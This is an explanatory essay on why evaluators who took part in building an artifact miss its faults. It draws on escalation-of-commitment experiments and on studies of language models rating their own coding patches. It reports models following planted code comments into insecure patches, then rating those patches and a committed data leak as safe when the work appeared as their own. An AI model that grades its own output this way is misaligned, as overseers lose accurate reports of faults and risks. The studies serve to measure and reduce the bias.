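# Why evaluators involved in building an AI system miss its failures

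## What evaluators detect and what counts as involvement

People who help make a plan, a program or an AI system often judge its faults less well than people who had no part in it. AI models can show a similar weakness. This matters in practice because developers now use AI models to check a lot of work, and the model checking the work is often the one that did it.

One simple case is a coding agent, an AI model with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. A user describes a bug, and the agent writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix it. The user then asks the agent whether the patch is correct. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a system that automates this question. After the agent submits a patch, the system instructs it, up to three times, to act as a hostile reviewer of its own work. The instruction includes a specific warning against working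 out the right answer from what the current code returns. An agent that takes the current output as the right answer will find its patch correct whatever the patch does.

An artifact is the thing being judged, which here is the patch but could also be a plan, an answer or a trained AI system. The builder is the person or model that made the artifact or chose its design, and the evaluator is the person or model that judges whether it is sound. In the example, one model does both jobs. Its verdict is a miss if it passes a patch that leaves the bug in place, and a false alarm if it reports a fault in a patch that works.

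Counts of missed faults and false alarms mean little separately, because an evaluator that rejects everything never misses a fault and one that approves everything never raises a false alarm. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of how researchers assess automatic repairs, therefore recommends recording both how many incorrect patches an evaluator detects and how many correct ones it retains. Running the software's tests is not enough to establish that a patch is correct, since a wrong patch can pass all of them.

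### Language models as evaluators

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation piece by piece. Its knowledge comes partly from training and partly from the text it is processing at the time.

That text is the model's context. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for software developers, counts the model's own earlier replies as part of it, and these accumulate as a conversation goes on. An agent asked "is this patch correct?" right after writing the patch therefore still has its edits and its remarks about them in its context. A new conversation normally removes them, but Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes assistants that write notes in one conversation and load them at the start of the next, so traces of the old conversation may remain.

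A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, usually those of other models. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) distinguishes three formats, in which the judge picks the better of two answers, gives a number, or writes a critique against a list of criteria. Developers like model judges because they can evaluate many outputs quickly. *Metric Match* (2026) lists several known biases, including sensitivity to the order of the answers, a bias toward long answers, and a bias toward the judge's own output. Only the last of these relates to involvement, so a bad verdict from an involved evaluator may have another cause.

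Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured how inaccurate such verdicts can be. They had three leading models of the time attempt 100 difficult repair tasks from real software projects. A second agent, running on the same model, then read each patch and estimated the probability that it worked. The reviewers running on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of the patches worked. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%. The reviewers were too generous on average, but the averages don't show whether they were generous to every patch or mainly to the broken ones, and the remedy depends on which it was.

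### General and selective leniency

An evaluator that becomes lenient about everything raises all its scores by about the same amount. Good work still scores higher than bad work, so whoever uses the scores can correct for the leniency by raising the pass mark. If the evaluator becomes lenient about faulty work in particular, the scores of faulty items overlap more with those of sound ones, and no pass mark separates them as well as before.

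Psychologists have long drawn a related distinction in signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell signal from noise from the readiness to report a signal. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (Anderson, 2015) illustrates it with two invented listeners, a spiritualist and a sceptic, who try to hear faint voices in clips of radio noise. The spiritualist reports a voice in 92% of the clips that contain one and in 48% of the clips that are pure noise. The sceptic reports a voice in 58% and 9% of them, respectively. Their sensitivity, as the theory measures it, is nearly the same, at 1.46 for the spiritualist and 1.54 for the sceptic, but the sceptic needs more evidence before reporting a voice. A generally lenient evaluator is like the sceptic. It needs more evidence before it reports a fault, so it catches fewer faults and also raises fewer false alarms.

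The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) separates the two kinds of leniency. It is the chance that an evaluator rates a randomly chosen sound item above a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect evaluator gets 1.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, calculated the AUROC for one reader of CT scans from 109 patients. The reader had rated each scan on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". There were 58 normal scans and 51 abnormal ones, which gives 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan. The reader's ratings put 2,642 of those pairs in the right order, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC was 0.893. The calculation uses only the order of the ratings, so adding two points to every rating would not change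 the result.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator scores 1,000 items on a scale with no maximum, where higher is better. Of these, 100 are faulty, and their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The other 900 are sound, and their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The pass mark is 6. This is one and a half standard deviations above the faulty mean, so about 6.7% of the faulty items pass, and the evaluator misses about 7 faults. It is also two and a half standard deviations below the sound mean, so the evaluator wrongly fails about 6 sound items, which are false alarms. Suppose the evaluator's involvement then adds 2 points, either to the scores of the faulty items alone or to all scores.

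| Effect of involvement | Pass mark | Misses (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0.99 |
| Faulty items rise by 2 | 6 | 31 | 6 | 0.94 |
| Faulty items rise by 2 | 8 | 7 | 278 | 0.94 |
| All items rise by 2 | 6 | 31 | 0 | 0.99 |
| All items rise by 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0.99 |

At the old pass mark, both kinds of leniency let through 31 faults, so a manager who only counts misses cannot tell them apart. Raising the mark to 8 brings the misses back to 7 in both cases. This fully corrects general leniency, but after selective leniency it produces about 278 false alarms instead of about 6, and someone has to investigate each one. Selective leniency lowers AUROC only from 0.99 to 0.94, but sound items outnumber faulty ones nine to one here, so even a modest overlap between the two groups causes many false alarms.

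The example needs a scale with no maximum, but real scales have one. If scores stop at 10, general leniency becomes partly selective, because it can raise the scores of faulty items more than those of sound items already near 10. Something similar happened when Kaddour and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to predict success before any patch existed. Its estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another.

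The same study shows this distinction in reverse, because the researchers tried to make their reviewers stricter. They told the reviewers to hunt for bugs before giving a probability, then compared how far the estimates fell for working and broken patches. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates shifted generally, falling by 0.11 for working patches and 0.12 for broken ones, and its AUROC went from 0.58 to 0.55. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 0.08 for working patches and 0.16 for broken ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC also rose, from 0.51 to 0.57. Neither increase was statistically significant, and with only 100 tasks per model, they are weak evidence. The evidence for selective leniency is firmer elsewhere. For example, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that when models rated patches from their own conversation, scores rose more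 for incorrect patches than for correct ones.

A general shift in a judge's scores is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge's scores averaged 3.02 where the human scores averaged 3.78, and about 100 labelled examples were enough to close the gap with any of the four corrections the study compared. The paper notes that this proves little, because giving every answer the average score would have done just as well. Similarly, a simple statistical recalibration of Kaddour and colleagues' GPT reviewers cut the typical gap between their stated confidence and the actual success rate from 0.42 to 0.01. But this kind of recalibration does not change how the reviewers rank the patches, so their AUROC stays at 0.58 and they remain poor at picking out the broken ones.

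### Forms of involvement

"Involvement" covers several different relations between an evaluator and an artifact:

- making it, as when an agent writes the patch it later reviews;
- choosing it, as when a manager picks a design that other people then carry out;
- watching it being made, for example by sitting in on every progress meeting;
- sharing training or background with the builder, as a second copy of the same model does, or an engineer from the same school of thought;
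- gaining from its success, through pay, reputation or a contract.

An evaluator is involved if at least one of these relations applies. A fresh evaluator has not seen the artifact or the history of how it was made, though it may still share the builder's training or have a financial stake in the result.

The forms of involvement often occur together, since the engineer who designs a system usually also watches it develop and earns a bonus when it ships, but one can occur without the others. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had written none of the patches they judged, but they ran on the same model as the agents that wrote them. A shareholder may profit from a product without having seen any of its code. Involvement in one form need not produce leniency. When Kaddour and colleagues had agents watch an attempt in progress, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from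 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the true success rate of 27%. The estimates fell about as much for attempts that went on to succeed as for those that failed, so the decline gave almost no indication of which attempts would fail.

The forms of involvement can occur separately, so a remedy for one can leave another untouched. Moving the review to a new conversation removes the history of the work, but the reviewing model still shares its training with the builder. Using a different model may reduce that overlap, but this needs checking. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures whether several judges tend to err together separately from how accurate each one is. Neither step helps when a reviewer's pay depends on a launch date.

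Older professions have written the same view into their rules. The international code of ethics for accountants, IESBA (2021), lists separate threats to sound judgement, including self-interest, self-review (relying on an earlier judgement by oneself or a colleague) and familiarity (too much sympathy after a long or close relationship). One circumstance may create several threats, and accountants must identify and address them. NASA's *IV&V Overview*, which describes the agency's independent checking of software, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. Reviewers can form their own technical view of a program while the development team still sets their schedule and pays for their work.

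Involvement also brings knowledge. Someone who helped build a system may know which parts the team rushed and which assumptions nobody tested, while an outsider may need weeks to find that out. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied this trade-off at the US National Institutes of Health, where scientists review one another's applications for research money. Reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased about them. The gain from expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so excluding such reviewers to reduce bias also loses useful expertise.

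Li's case also suggests that general leniency can distort a ranking. As Li explained to Kellogg Insight, a business school's research magazine, a reviewer who on average prefers applicants from their own field will sometimes rank a weaker one above a stronger outsider. The reviewer may still rank applicants within the field well. The error appears when favoured and unfavoured work compete on one list, and raising the pass mark for everyone does not remove it.

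Closeness does not always make evaluators more lenient, either. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) reports that reviewers whose expertise was closer to an applicant's gave harsher evaluations. Studies of any form of involvement should therefore measure its net effect. The cleanest way is to give involved and uninvolved evaluators the same artifacts, with faults already known to the experimenter, and compare their misses, false alarms and AUROC.

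## Commitment to a plan one has chosen

Psychologists have studied for about fifty years how choosing a plan affects the chooser's later decisions about it. They call the effect escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it or has already invested in it. Most of their experiments measure how much money people spend after bad news. Because spending depends on more than how well people see what went wrong, only part of this research bears on evaluators.

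### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) set the pattern for later research. In his experiment, 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois made financial decisions for a fictional company with a consumer products division and an industrial products division. Profits in both had been falling for years. The company had an extra $10 million for research and development, all of which had to go to one division. About half of the students (the choosers) picked the division themselves. The others (the inheritors) learned that a previous financial officer had picked it.

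The students then saw the results of the next five years. In the good version, the funded division had returned to profit while the other kept declining, and the bad version showed the reverse. Finally, each student split another $20 million between the two divisions. Staw measured commitment by the amount given to the division the student had funded the first time.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that, among participants who had chosen the first division to fund, those who saw bad results gave it an average of 64.8% of the new money, compared with 46.0% for those who saw good results. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 400 American adults recruited online, in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*. The table shows the average amount given to the division funded first, in millions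 of dollars.

| Who made the first choice | Results | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Bad | 13.0 | 8.4 |
| Participant | Good | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Predecessor | Bad | about 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Predecessor | Good | about 8.4 | 9.0 |

The two averages for Staw's inheritors are estimates calculated from his test statistics and the choosers' averages. The test statistics give the relative sizes of the differences between the four groups, and the choosers' averages convert those into actual values. The calculation assumes that the groups were about equal in size.

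In Staw's experiment, people who had chosen the original investment and then saw bad results put in about $3.5 million more than people who saw the same figures but had inherited the choice. Nobody can say what the correct split of the money was, so researchers use the second group as a stand-in for an impartial decision-maker and treat the gap between the groups as the sign of escalation.

### Proposed causes

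Staw's own explanation was self-justification. People like to think of themselves as competent, and a bad result suggests that they made a mistake. Giving up on the division would mean admitting the mistake, whereas another investment might still turn the original choice into a success. If this is the cause, responsibility should matter after bad results but matter little after good ones, because a successful choice needs no defence. This fits Staw's results, in which choosers gave the division about $3.5 million more than inheritors did after bad results, but less than $1 million more after good ones.

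The 2025 results fit self-justification much less well. The gap between choosers and inheritors was $1.4 million after bad results and $2.5 million after good ones. The difference between those gaps could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the larger gap after bad results that self-justification predicts. Dhanda and colleagues still count the overall effect of responsibility as support for self-justification. That seems generous, because choosers whose division had done well were at least as attached to it as those whose division had failed.

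Prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, offers a related explanation. Choosers may feel the bad results as their own loss, and people tend to take bigger risks to recover a loss. Inheritors never made the investment, so they have no loss to recover. Like self-justification, this explanation predicts a larger gap between choosers and inheritors after bad results, so the amounts alone cannot show which explanation is right. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change how the loss is presented while keeping responsibility for it the same.

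Sunk costs are money, time or effort already spent that nobody can get back. According to economic theory, people should ignore them, but they often don't. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 98 measurements of this effect and found clear evidence for it overall, though individual studies vary a good deal. In one study they review, people became more willing to fund a project as the share of its budget already spent went up. In another, most players of a computer game about digging for treasure on islands ignored what they had spent to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging.

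Sunk costs alone can't explain the gap Staw found between the two roles. The company had spent the same $10 million whoever made the decision, so a person who only hated waste would have been equally inclined to keep investing in either role. An experiment can separate the effects of spending and responsibility by independently varying the amount already spent and who made the decision. If only the amount matters, handing the decision to a newcomer won't help, because the newcomer inherits the spending.

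A more mundane explanation is preference. Choosers got the division they liked better, while the experimenter assigned some inheritors a division they would not have picked. Choosers may therefore put more money into the first division simply because they thought it was the better bet from the start and still do. If so, the gap should disappear when choosers are compared only with inheritors who would have made the same choice.

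Choosing a plan oneself seems to add some commitment to it beyond what preference explains. In the experiments reported in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), the first investment was made either by the participant or by a computer, which chose at random or picked the option with the highest expected value. Participants were more likely to keep investing after their own choice than after either kind of computer choice, even after the analysis controlled for which option they had preferred. This held even when they knew that the computer had chosen optimally, so a belief that they had chosen well cannot fully explain the effect.

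Preference still matters when choosing an evaluator. A reviewer who had no part in a decision but would have made the same one may share the chooser's optimism. If that optimism comes mostly from preferring the plan rather than from having chosen it, such a reviewer would be little help despite being formally independent.

The last explanation is that people want to look consistent to others, which predicts more escalation in front of an audience than in private. Some evidence suggests that audiences reward persistence. Umphres (2020), in a Harvard dissertation, reports four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults in total. Participants rated decision-makers who continued after a prior investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. When there was no prior investment, they rated those who stopped higher. The qualities they rated are close to trustworthiness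 but not the same. A manager who persists for the sake of reputation may be acting sensibly in their own interest.

Persistence earns approval, but this does not show that people persist in order to earn it. Simonson and Staw (1992) ran a better test by varying what people were accountable for. They found less escalation when participants were accountable for how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) did not reproduce the original effects in a first experiment that followed the materials and procedure as closely as possible. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger manipulation. FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts records the two-study replication as failed in its entry *Deescalation strategies*.

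### Searching for evidence and evaluating it

Self-justification and loss framing both describe someone who knows how badly a plan is going and invests anyway. People who chose a plan might also misjudge how badly it is going. In *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) examined whether such people look mainly for information that supports their choice, and whether they give supporting information too much credit even when they look at both sides.

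Many researchers had considered biased search an established fact, largely because of a 1987 experiment by Conlon and Parks with only 12 people in each group. People who had made the original decision and then seen bad results tended to ask for information about the project's past, which Conlon and Parks took as an attempt to defend that decision. However, the most popular item was a report on the last five years of research projects and the reasons for their successes and failures, which anyone trying to make a good second decision might want. When Schultze and colleagues had a separate group rate the items, the group rated this report more useful for the decision than the others.

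Their first experiment repeated the 1987 study with 269 students, 176 of whom could ask for information. These students saw the original items and summaries of four expert opinions, two defending the first investment and two criticising it, and picked one. Among students who had chosen the first investment themselves and seen bad results, 39% picked an opinion defending it, compared with 46% of everyone else, so if anything they leaned towards criticism.

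The second experiment gave participants more opportunity to search in a biased way. The 204 participants could read up to six of twelve expert reports, half recommending more investment in the failing division and half advising against it. The choosers also expected the researchers to show their photograph and decisions at a scientific conference. People read 5.8 reports on average, split almost evenly between the two sides, whether or not they had made the first choice. The choosers still invested more, €10.0 million compared with €8.6 million for the other participants.

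This experiment also offers a rough test of whether the wish to look consistent explains the effect. Its gap of €1.4 million was smaller than those in the next two experiments, which had no conference or photograph. The threat of an audience therefore did not produce an unusually large effect, though comparisons between experiments are loose and the photograph did not clearly make people feel more responsible than the usual procedure did.

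In the third experiment, 164 participants chose four of eight reports, read them, and rated each from 0 to 10 for credibility, relevance and the expertise of its author. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 20 people who had read the same reports without making any investment decision. They calculated a bias score from the differences. The score is positive if a participant rated reports in favour of investing higher than the comparison group did, or rated reports against investing lower.

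The search was again balanced, but choosers' ratings were biased, with an average bias score of 0.40. Inheritors averaged −0.01, almost exactly the same as people with no decision to make. Choosers then put €11.5 million into the failing division, while inheritors put in €8.7 million.

The fourth experiment removed the search and gave all 204 participants four reports, two for investing and two against. The researchers had written a strong and a weak version of each side's case, and varied which version people read. The weak versions contained contradictory arguments and unrealistic assumptions. Choosers again rated the reports as more favourable to investing than inheritors did, with a bias score of 0.17 compared with −0.31. They also invested more again, at €10.1 million compared with €7.7 million. The strength of the reports had no detectable effect on the gap in ratings.

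In both experiments, the ratings explained roughly a third of the extra investment. If choosers invest more partly because they read the reports differently, then being a chooser should predict investment less strongly once the ratings are held constant. The standardised coefficient for responsibility, which measures how strongly being a chooser predicts investment, fell from 0.31 to 0.21 in the third experiment and from 0.26 to 0.16 in the fourth.

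This kind of analysis cannot establish whether the bias or the decision came first, because a chooser who had already decided to invest might have rated the reports to match. The fourth experiment partly addresses this. People invested €9.8 million when the case for investing was strong and €7.5 million when it was weak, so they were evidently paying attention to the reports and had not simply made up their minds. But the researchers varied only the quality of the reports and measured the bias without varying it, so some of the bias may still have followed from the decision.

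The bias was also fairly small. In the fourth experiment, choosers and inheritors differed by about half a point, around a fifth of the difference that people saw between strong and weak reports. Of those who read both kinds, 85% rated the strong ones higher. Choosing a division biased how people read the evidence, but they could still recognize bad arguments. The bias would matter most when the evidence was close.

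The third and fourth experiments differ in whose judgement seemed to be off. In the third, only the choosers departed from the comparison group. In the fourth, the choosers' score was not reliably different from zero, and the gap came mostly from inheritors, who leaned towards giving up. Schultze and colleagues point out that the fourth experiment's comparison group had initially rated the reports against investing slightly higher, by 0.22 points. Adding this to the scores gives 0.39 for choosers and −0.09 for inheritors, which resembles the third experiment's result. The adjustment is reasonable, but the 0.22-point difference could easily be due to chance. It is also possible that people who take over someone else's failing project are too ready to write it off.

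A common safeguard is to require reviewers to consult critics as well as supporters. These choosers did so without being told to, but then rated the critics lower. Drawing on earlier research, Schultze and colleagues suggest that people examine unwelcome information more closely and so find more wrong with it. If so, a builder who reads every bug report carefully may still dismiss too many of them.

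Two older studies come closer to judging an artifact, because they found the bias in an evaluation, with no second investment involved. In Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) and Schoorman (1988), participants rated the poor performance of an employee. Those who had helped select that person for the job gave higher ratings than those who had not.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Attempts to replicate Staw's experiment have had mixed results, partly because it combines two different claims. One is that people put more money into an option they chose themselves. The other is that they put more money into a failing option than into a succeeding one.

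Later studies have given the claim about failing options little support. An early replication by Singer and Singer, which Armstrong and colleagues describe, put 96 people in the position of Staw's choosers after bad results. They reinvested 46% of the money, compared with 64.8% in the original study. Armstrong and colleagues then changed the problem from research to advertising and product design, and ran seven comparisons with 365 students, all of them choosers. The students reinvested an average of 54% after bad results and 55% after good ones, and in five of the seven comparisons the failing division got less than the successful one. These studies don't test the effect of responsibility, because they included no inheritors.

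Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), writing in *Economics and Business Review*, included inheritors, participants who took over a decision someone else had made. They translated Staw's materials into Polish and had 365 usable participants, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect about half the size of Staw's. They found no effect of responsibility (p = 0.83). People gave more money to whichever division was doing well. The paper describes this as consistent with Staw, but Staw had found the reverse.

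Staw required participants who had made the first decision themselves to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left that step out, arguing that the theory never mentions written reasons and that writing them might affect memory. Those are reasonable grounds, but writing down reasons may also help commit people to a choice. If so, the Polish study tested a weaker form of involvement, less like that of an engineer who has written a design document.

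Dhanda and colleagues preregistered their replication, filing their plan before they collected the data. They found the responsibility effect, with choosers investing 0.41 standard deviations more than inheritors, close to the 0.49 in the original. But successful divisions got more money than failing ones, again the reverse of Staw's result, and choosers who had seen bad results no longer invested the most. In the same paper, they also tested responsibility with a story in which the participant decides whether to continue a $10 bet that a bus will arrive soon. Among 568 people, it made no difference whether they or a friend had made the bet.

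The Göttingen experiments by Schultze and colleagues add three results that support the responsibility effect. Their first experiment is less clear, because when students could ask for information, those who had chosen the plan and those who had inherited it invested about the same after bad results. The students never saw the information they asked for, which may have made the task feel odd. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists one further replication, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), with a mixed outcome.

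*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of the earlier literature, compared many possible causes of escalation and the theories behind them. It appeared nine years before the Polish study and thirteen before the preregistered one, so its average over older studies cannot settle a disagreement between these two, particularly if journals were less willing to print null results.

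The responsibility effect is probably real and moderate in size, usually between 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations where it appears. It also depends on the setting in ways nobody has worked out, since it did not appear in one large study or in one different scenario. The claim that failure itself makes people invest more money has much weaker support. People seem to be attached to their own choices whether the results are good or bad.

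### Reinvestment as a measure of judgement

Even firm evidence that people invest more in a plan they chose would only partly answer whether evaluators miss its failures. Armstrong and colleagues object that escalation studies had not shown that the decisions were wrong. Staw's students did not have enough information to work out which division would earn more, so a sensible person could have defended funding either. Because there was no right answer, the students' choices cannot be counted as misses or false alarms.

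The 2023 experiments in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* are better in this respect because their options had known expected values. Participants made decisions with a lower expected value when they had made the first choice themselves, but people can make worse decisions even when they fully understand the situation.

An engineer who asks for another six months on a troubled system may have found the fault and want time to repair it, may know that the project is hopeless and be afraid to admit it, or may have read the failure reports and honestly found them unconvincing. In the first two cases, the engineer could accurately describe in private what is wrong. Only the third is a failure of evaluation, but all three look the same in the budget. A stopping rule set in advance could halt the spending in every case, though it would not make the engineer better at recognising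 the fault.

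## Models judging work from their own conversation

An experimenter can ask a language model to rate its patch in the conversation that produced it, then ask the same model again in a new conversation. If the experimenter also knows whether the patch works, the two ratings show how the conversation affected the model's judgement. This is close to comparing a person's verdict on their own patch with the one they would have given as a stranger, which is impossible because a person cannot forget having written it. Staw's investment task could not show this kind of effect because it had no right answer.

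### The same patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues ran this comparison to measure self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They took bug reports from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems that come with tests, and kept the ones that an older and weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible. Each model wrote a patch, and the tests showed whether it worked. The model also rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale, in three arrangements:

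- in a new conversation, where the user's message presents the patch without naming its author;
- in the same reply, where the model writes the patch and immediately rates it;
- in the next turn, where the patch appears as the model's previous reply and the user then asks for a rating.

The AUROC for telling working patches from broken ones was 0.99 when the patches were rated in a new conversation. It fell to 0.89 in the same reply and 0.92 in the next turn. This means the ratings put a working and a broken patch in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a new conversation, 11% in the same reply and 8% in the next turn. The leniency was selective, because ratings of broken patches rose more than ratings of working ones.

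Shared training cannot explain the drop, because the reviewer is the same model in all three arrangements.

The starting point of 0.99 is unusually high, though. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers also saw patches without the conversation that had produced them, but their AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58. The repair tasks in that study were evidently much harder to judge. On work like that, a fresh reviewer can barely tell good patches from bad ones, so self-attribution bias can't make its judgments much worse. The size of the drop on SWE-bench is therefore a poor predictor of the drop on other tasks.

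Khullar and colleagues also tested safety judgements. They planted code comments that looked like maintainers' notes and asked for something insecure, then kept only the patches in which the model complied. In one of these settings, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In another scenario, an AI assistant with access to company email could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but scored the same leak 0 when it had just committed it. Such reversals were rare, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction.

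Telling a model that it wrote the patch had little effect. When the insecure patches appeared in a new conversation and only the stated author changed, a model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point. The large shifts came when the patch appeared where the model's own output would be. So deleting the words "your patch" from a review prompt would do little if the patch remained in the model's earlier reply.

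Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of a patch, and the bias did not change consistently. It weakened in some cases, and they suggest this is because a long stretch of reasoning makes the conversation less like the one in which the model wrote the patch.

### Why tests on other authors' work hide the bias

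To test how well models review code, developers usually collect patches with known faults and run every candidate model on them. Using a fixed collection saves money and makes the models easy to compare, but the model reviewing the patches wrote none of them.

Khullar and colleagues inserted patches from one model into another model's side of the conversation, as if the second model had written them. Most of the bias on code correctness disappeared. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-reply and next-turn formats. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that reviewing in the same conversation doesn't reduce accuracy. The developer might then choose a pass mark that works well in testing but lets through too many faults once the model reviews its own patches.

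That comparison changes the reviewer as well as the author, so it cannot show by itself that authorship matters. Better evidence comes from a test in which many models rated one another's patches. Ratings rose most when the reviewer and the author were the same model. This also counts against the simpler explanation that a follow-up question leads to more lenient ratings than a fresh request, since that should raise the ratings of all patches by a similar amount.

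The full effect on code seems to require both that the model wrote the patch and that the conversation presents it as the model's own. Models rate their own patches accurately in a new conversation, and they are mostly accurate about patches they didn't write that are placed in their own replies. The researchers infer that a model somehow recognises its own answer, but they have not identified which cues it uses.

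Other tasks do not follow this rule as closely. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the experimenters had forced them to click it, so the bias can appear without a free choice. The effect often reversed for essays on ethical dilemmas, where seven of ten models judged a fixed essay to be more harmful when the conversation presented it as their own. Gemma 3 27B became harsher by 2.42 points on a ten-point scale, while Claude 3.5 Haiku became more lenient by 0.74. The models had not written these essays, and a model may disown text it would not have produced.

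The main study covers ten models, the newest of which is GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its tasks are short, whereas a coding agent may work through hundreds of steps before it reviews anything, and by then software may have replaced the early part of the conversation with a summary. In these longer sessions, which Khullar and colleagues did not test, the bias might grow as the agent makes more interdependent decisions, or it might fade as the original patch gets further back in the conversation.

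Repeated rounds of self-review raise a similar problem. If a model judges its answer too leniently in the first round, its favourable comments become part of the context for the next. None of these experiments measured whether this increases the bias, but more rounds do not guarantee better work. Huang and colleagues (2024), cited in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), found that models correcting themselves without outside information often failed to improve their accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

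### The self-correction blind spot

An evaluator may notice a mistake and mention it without being asked for a verdict. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models do this with errors in their own text.

Chat software labels each stretch of a conversation as coming from the user or from the model. Tsui placed the same wrong statement, such as "The answer is 3" in response to "What is 1 + 1?", under each label. The model replied to the statement when it had the user's label, and continued it as the start of its own reply when it had the model's label. The errors came from 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a planted mistake in the working, and 448 problems with real mistakes from earlier model solutions.

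The blind spot compares how often the model still reaches the right final answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A value of zero means the label makes no difference, and a negative value means the model recovers from its own errors more often than from the user's.

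Across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning the models corrected errors in their own text roughly a third as often as the same errors from a user. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, because each model could correct many of these errors when they came from the user.

However, Tsui never asked the models to check anything, so the results don't show what a model would say if asked for a review. A model that finds an error in the user's message is starting a new reply and can open with an objection. To correct an error in its own text, it has to interrupt or contradict a reply already in progress. The design cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of the position in the conversation, as Tsui acknowledges, so the blind spot may partly reflect a tendency to continue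 a reply once it has started.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In most of the collections that developers use to train ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no such words. In two collections of text from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections, its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the school mathematics problems, it fell from 97% to 35%.

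Tsui also measured how two small models' internal activity differed between their own errors and the user's. Shifting a model's activity toward the pattern for user errors made it correct more of its own errors. Adding "Wait" barely shifted the activity in that direction, so the word seems to work in some other way.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did better with errors in their own text. This is compatible with the finding that reasoning did not remove self-attribution bias, because catching a slip while working on a problem is a different task from grading a finished patch. A model could be good at correcting mistakes as it works and still grade its final submission too generously.

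The most important caution is that changing the apparent author left most natural errors uncorrected in Tsui's own test. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors the models could have caught, because a model that missed an error might have had the knowledge to correct it but failed to use it.

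*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests why planted and natural errors might differ. It found that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger model, and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to fix. An arithmetic slip is shallow, and any competent model can spot it on review. The errors that survive in a good model's work are more likely to come from a misunderstanding, which the model will still have when it reviews the work. The 64.5% therefore measures how strongly the label affects errors that a model can recognise, and is a poor guide to how many real faults a change of label would uncover.

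Chen and colleagues filled one gap in this work by explicitly asking the model to check. They left a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's recorded reasoning and told the model to audit it. In other runs, they gave the same instruction but also repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a calculator's output or a block of stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, repeating the claim in at least one of these places significantly raised the share of runs in which the model named and rejected it. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

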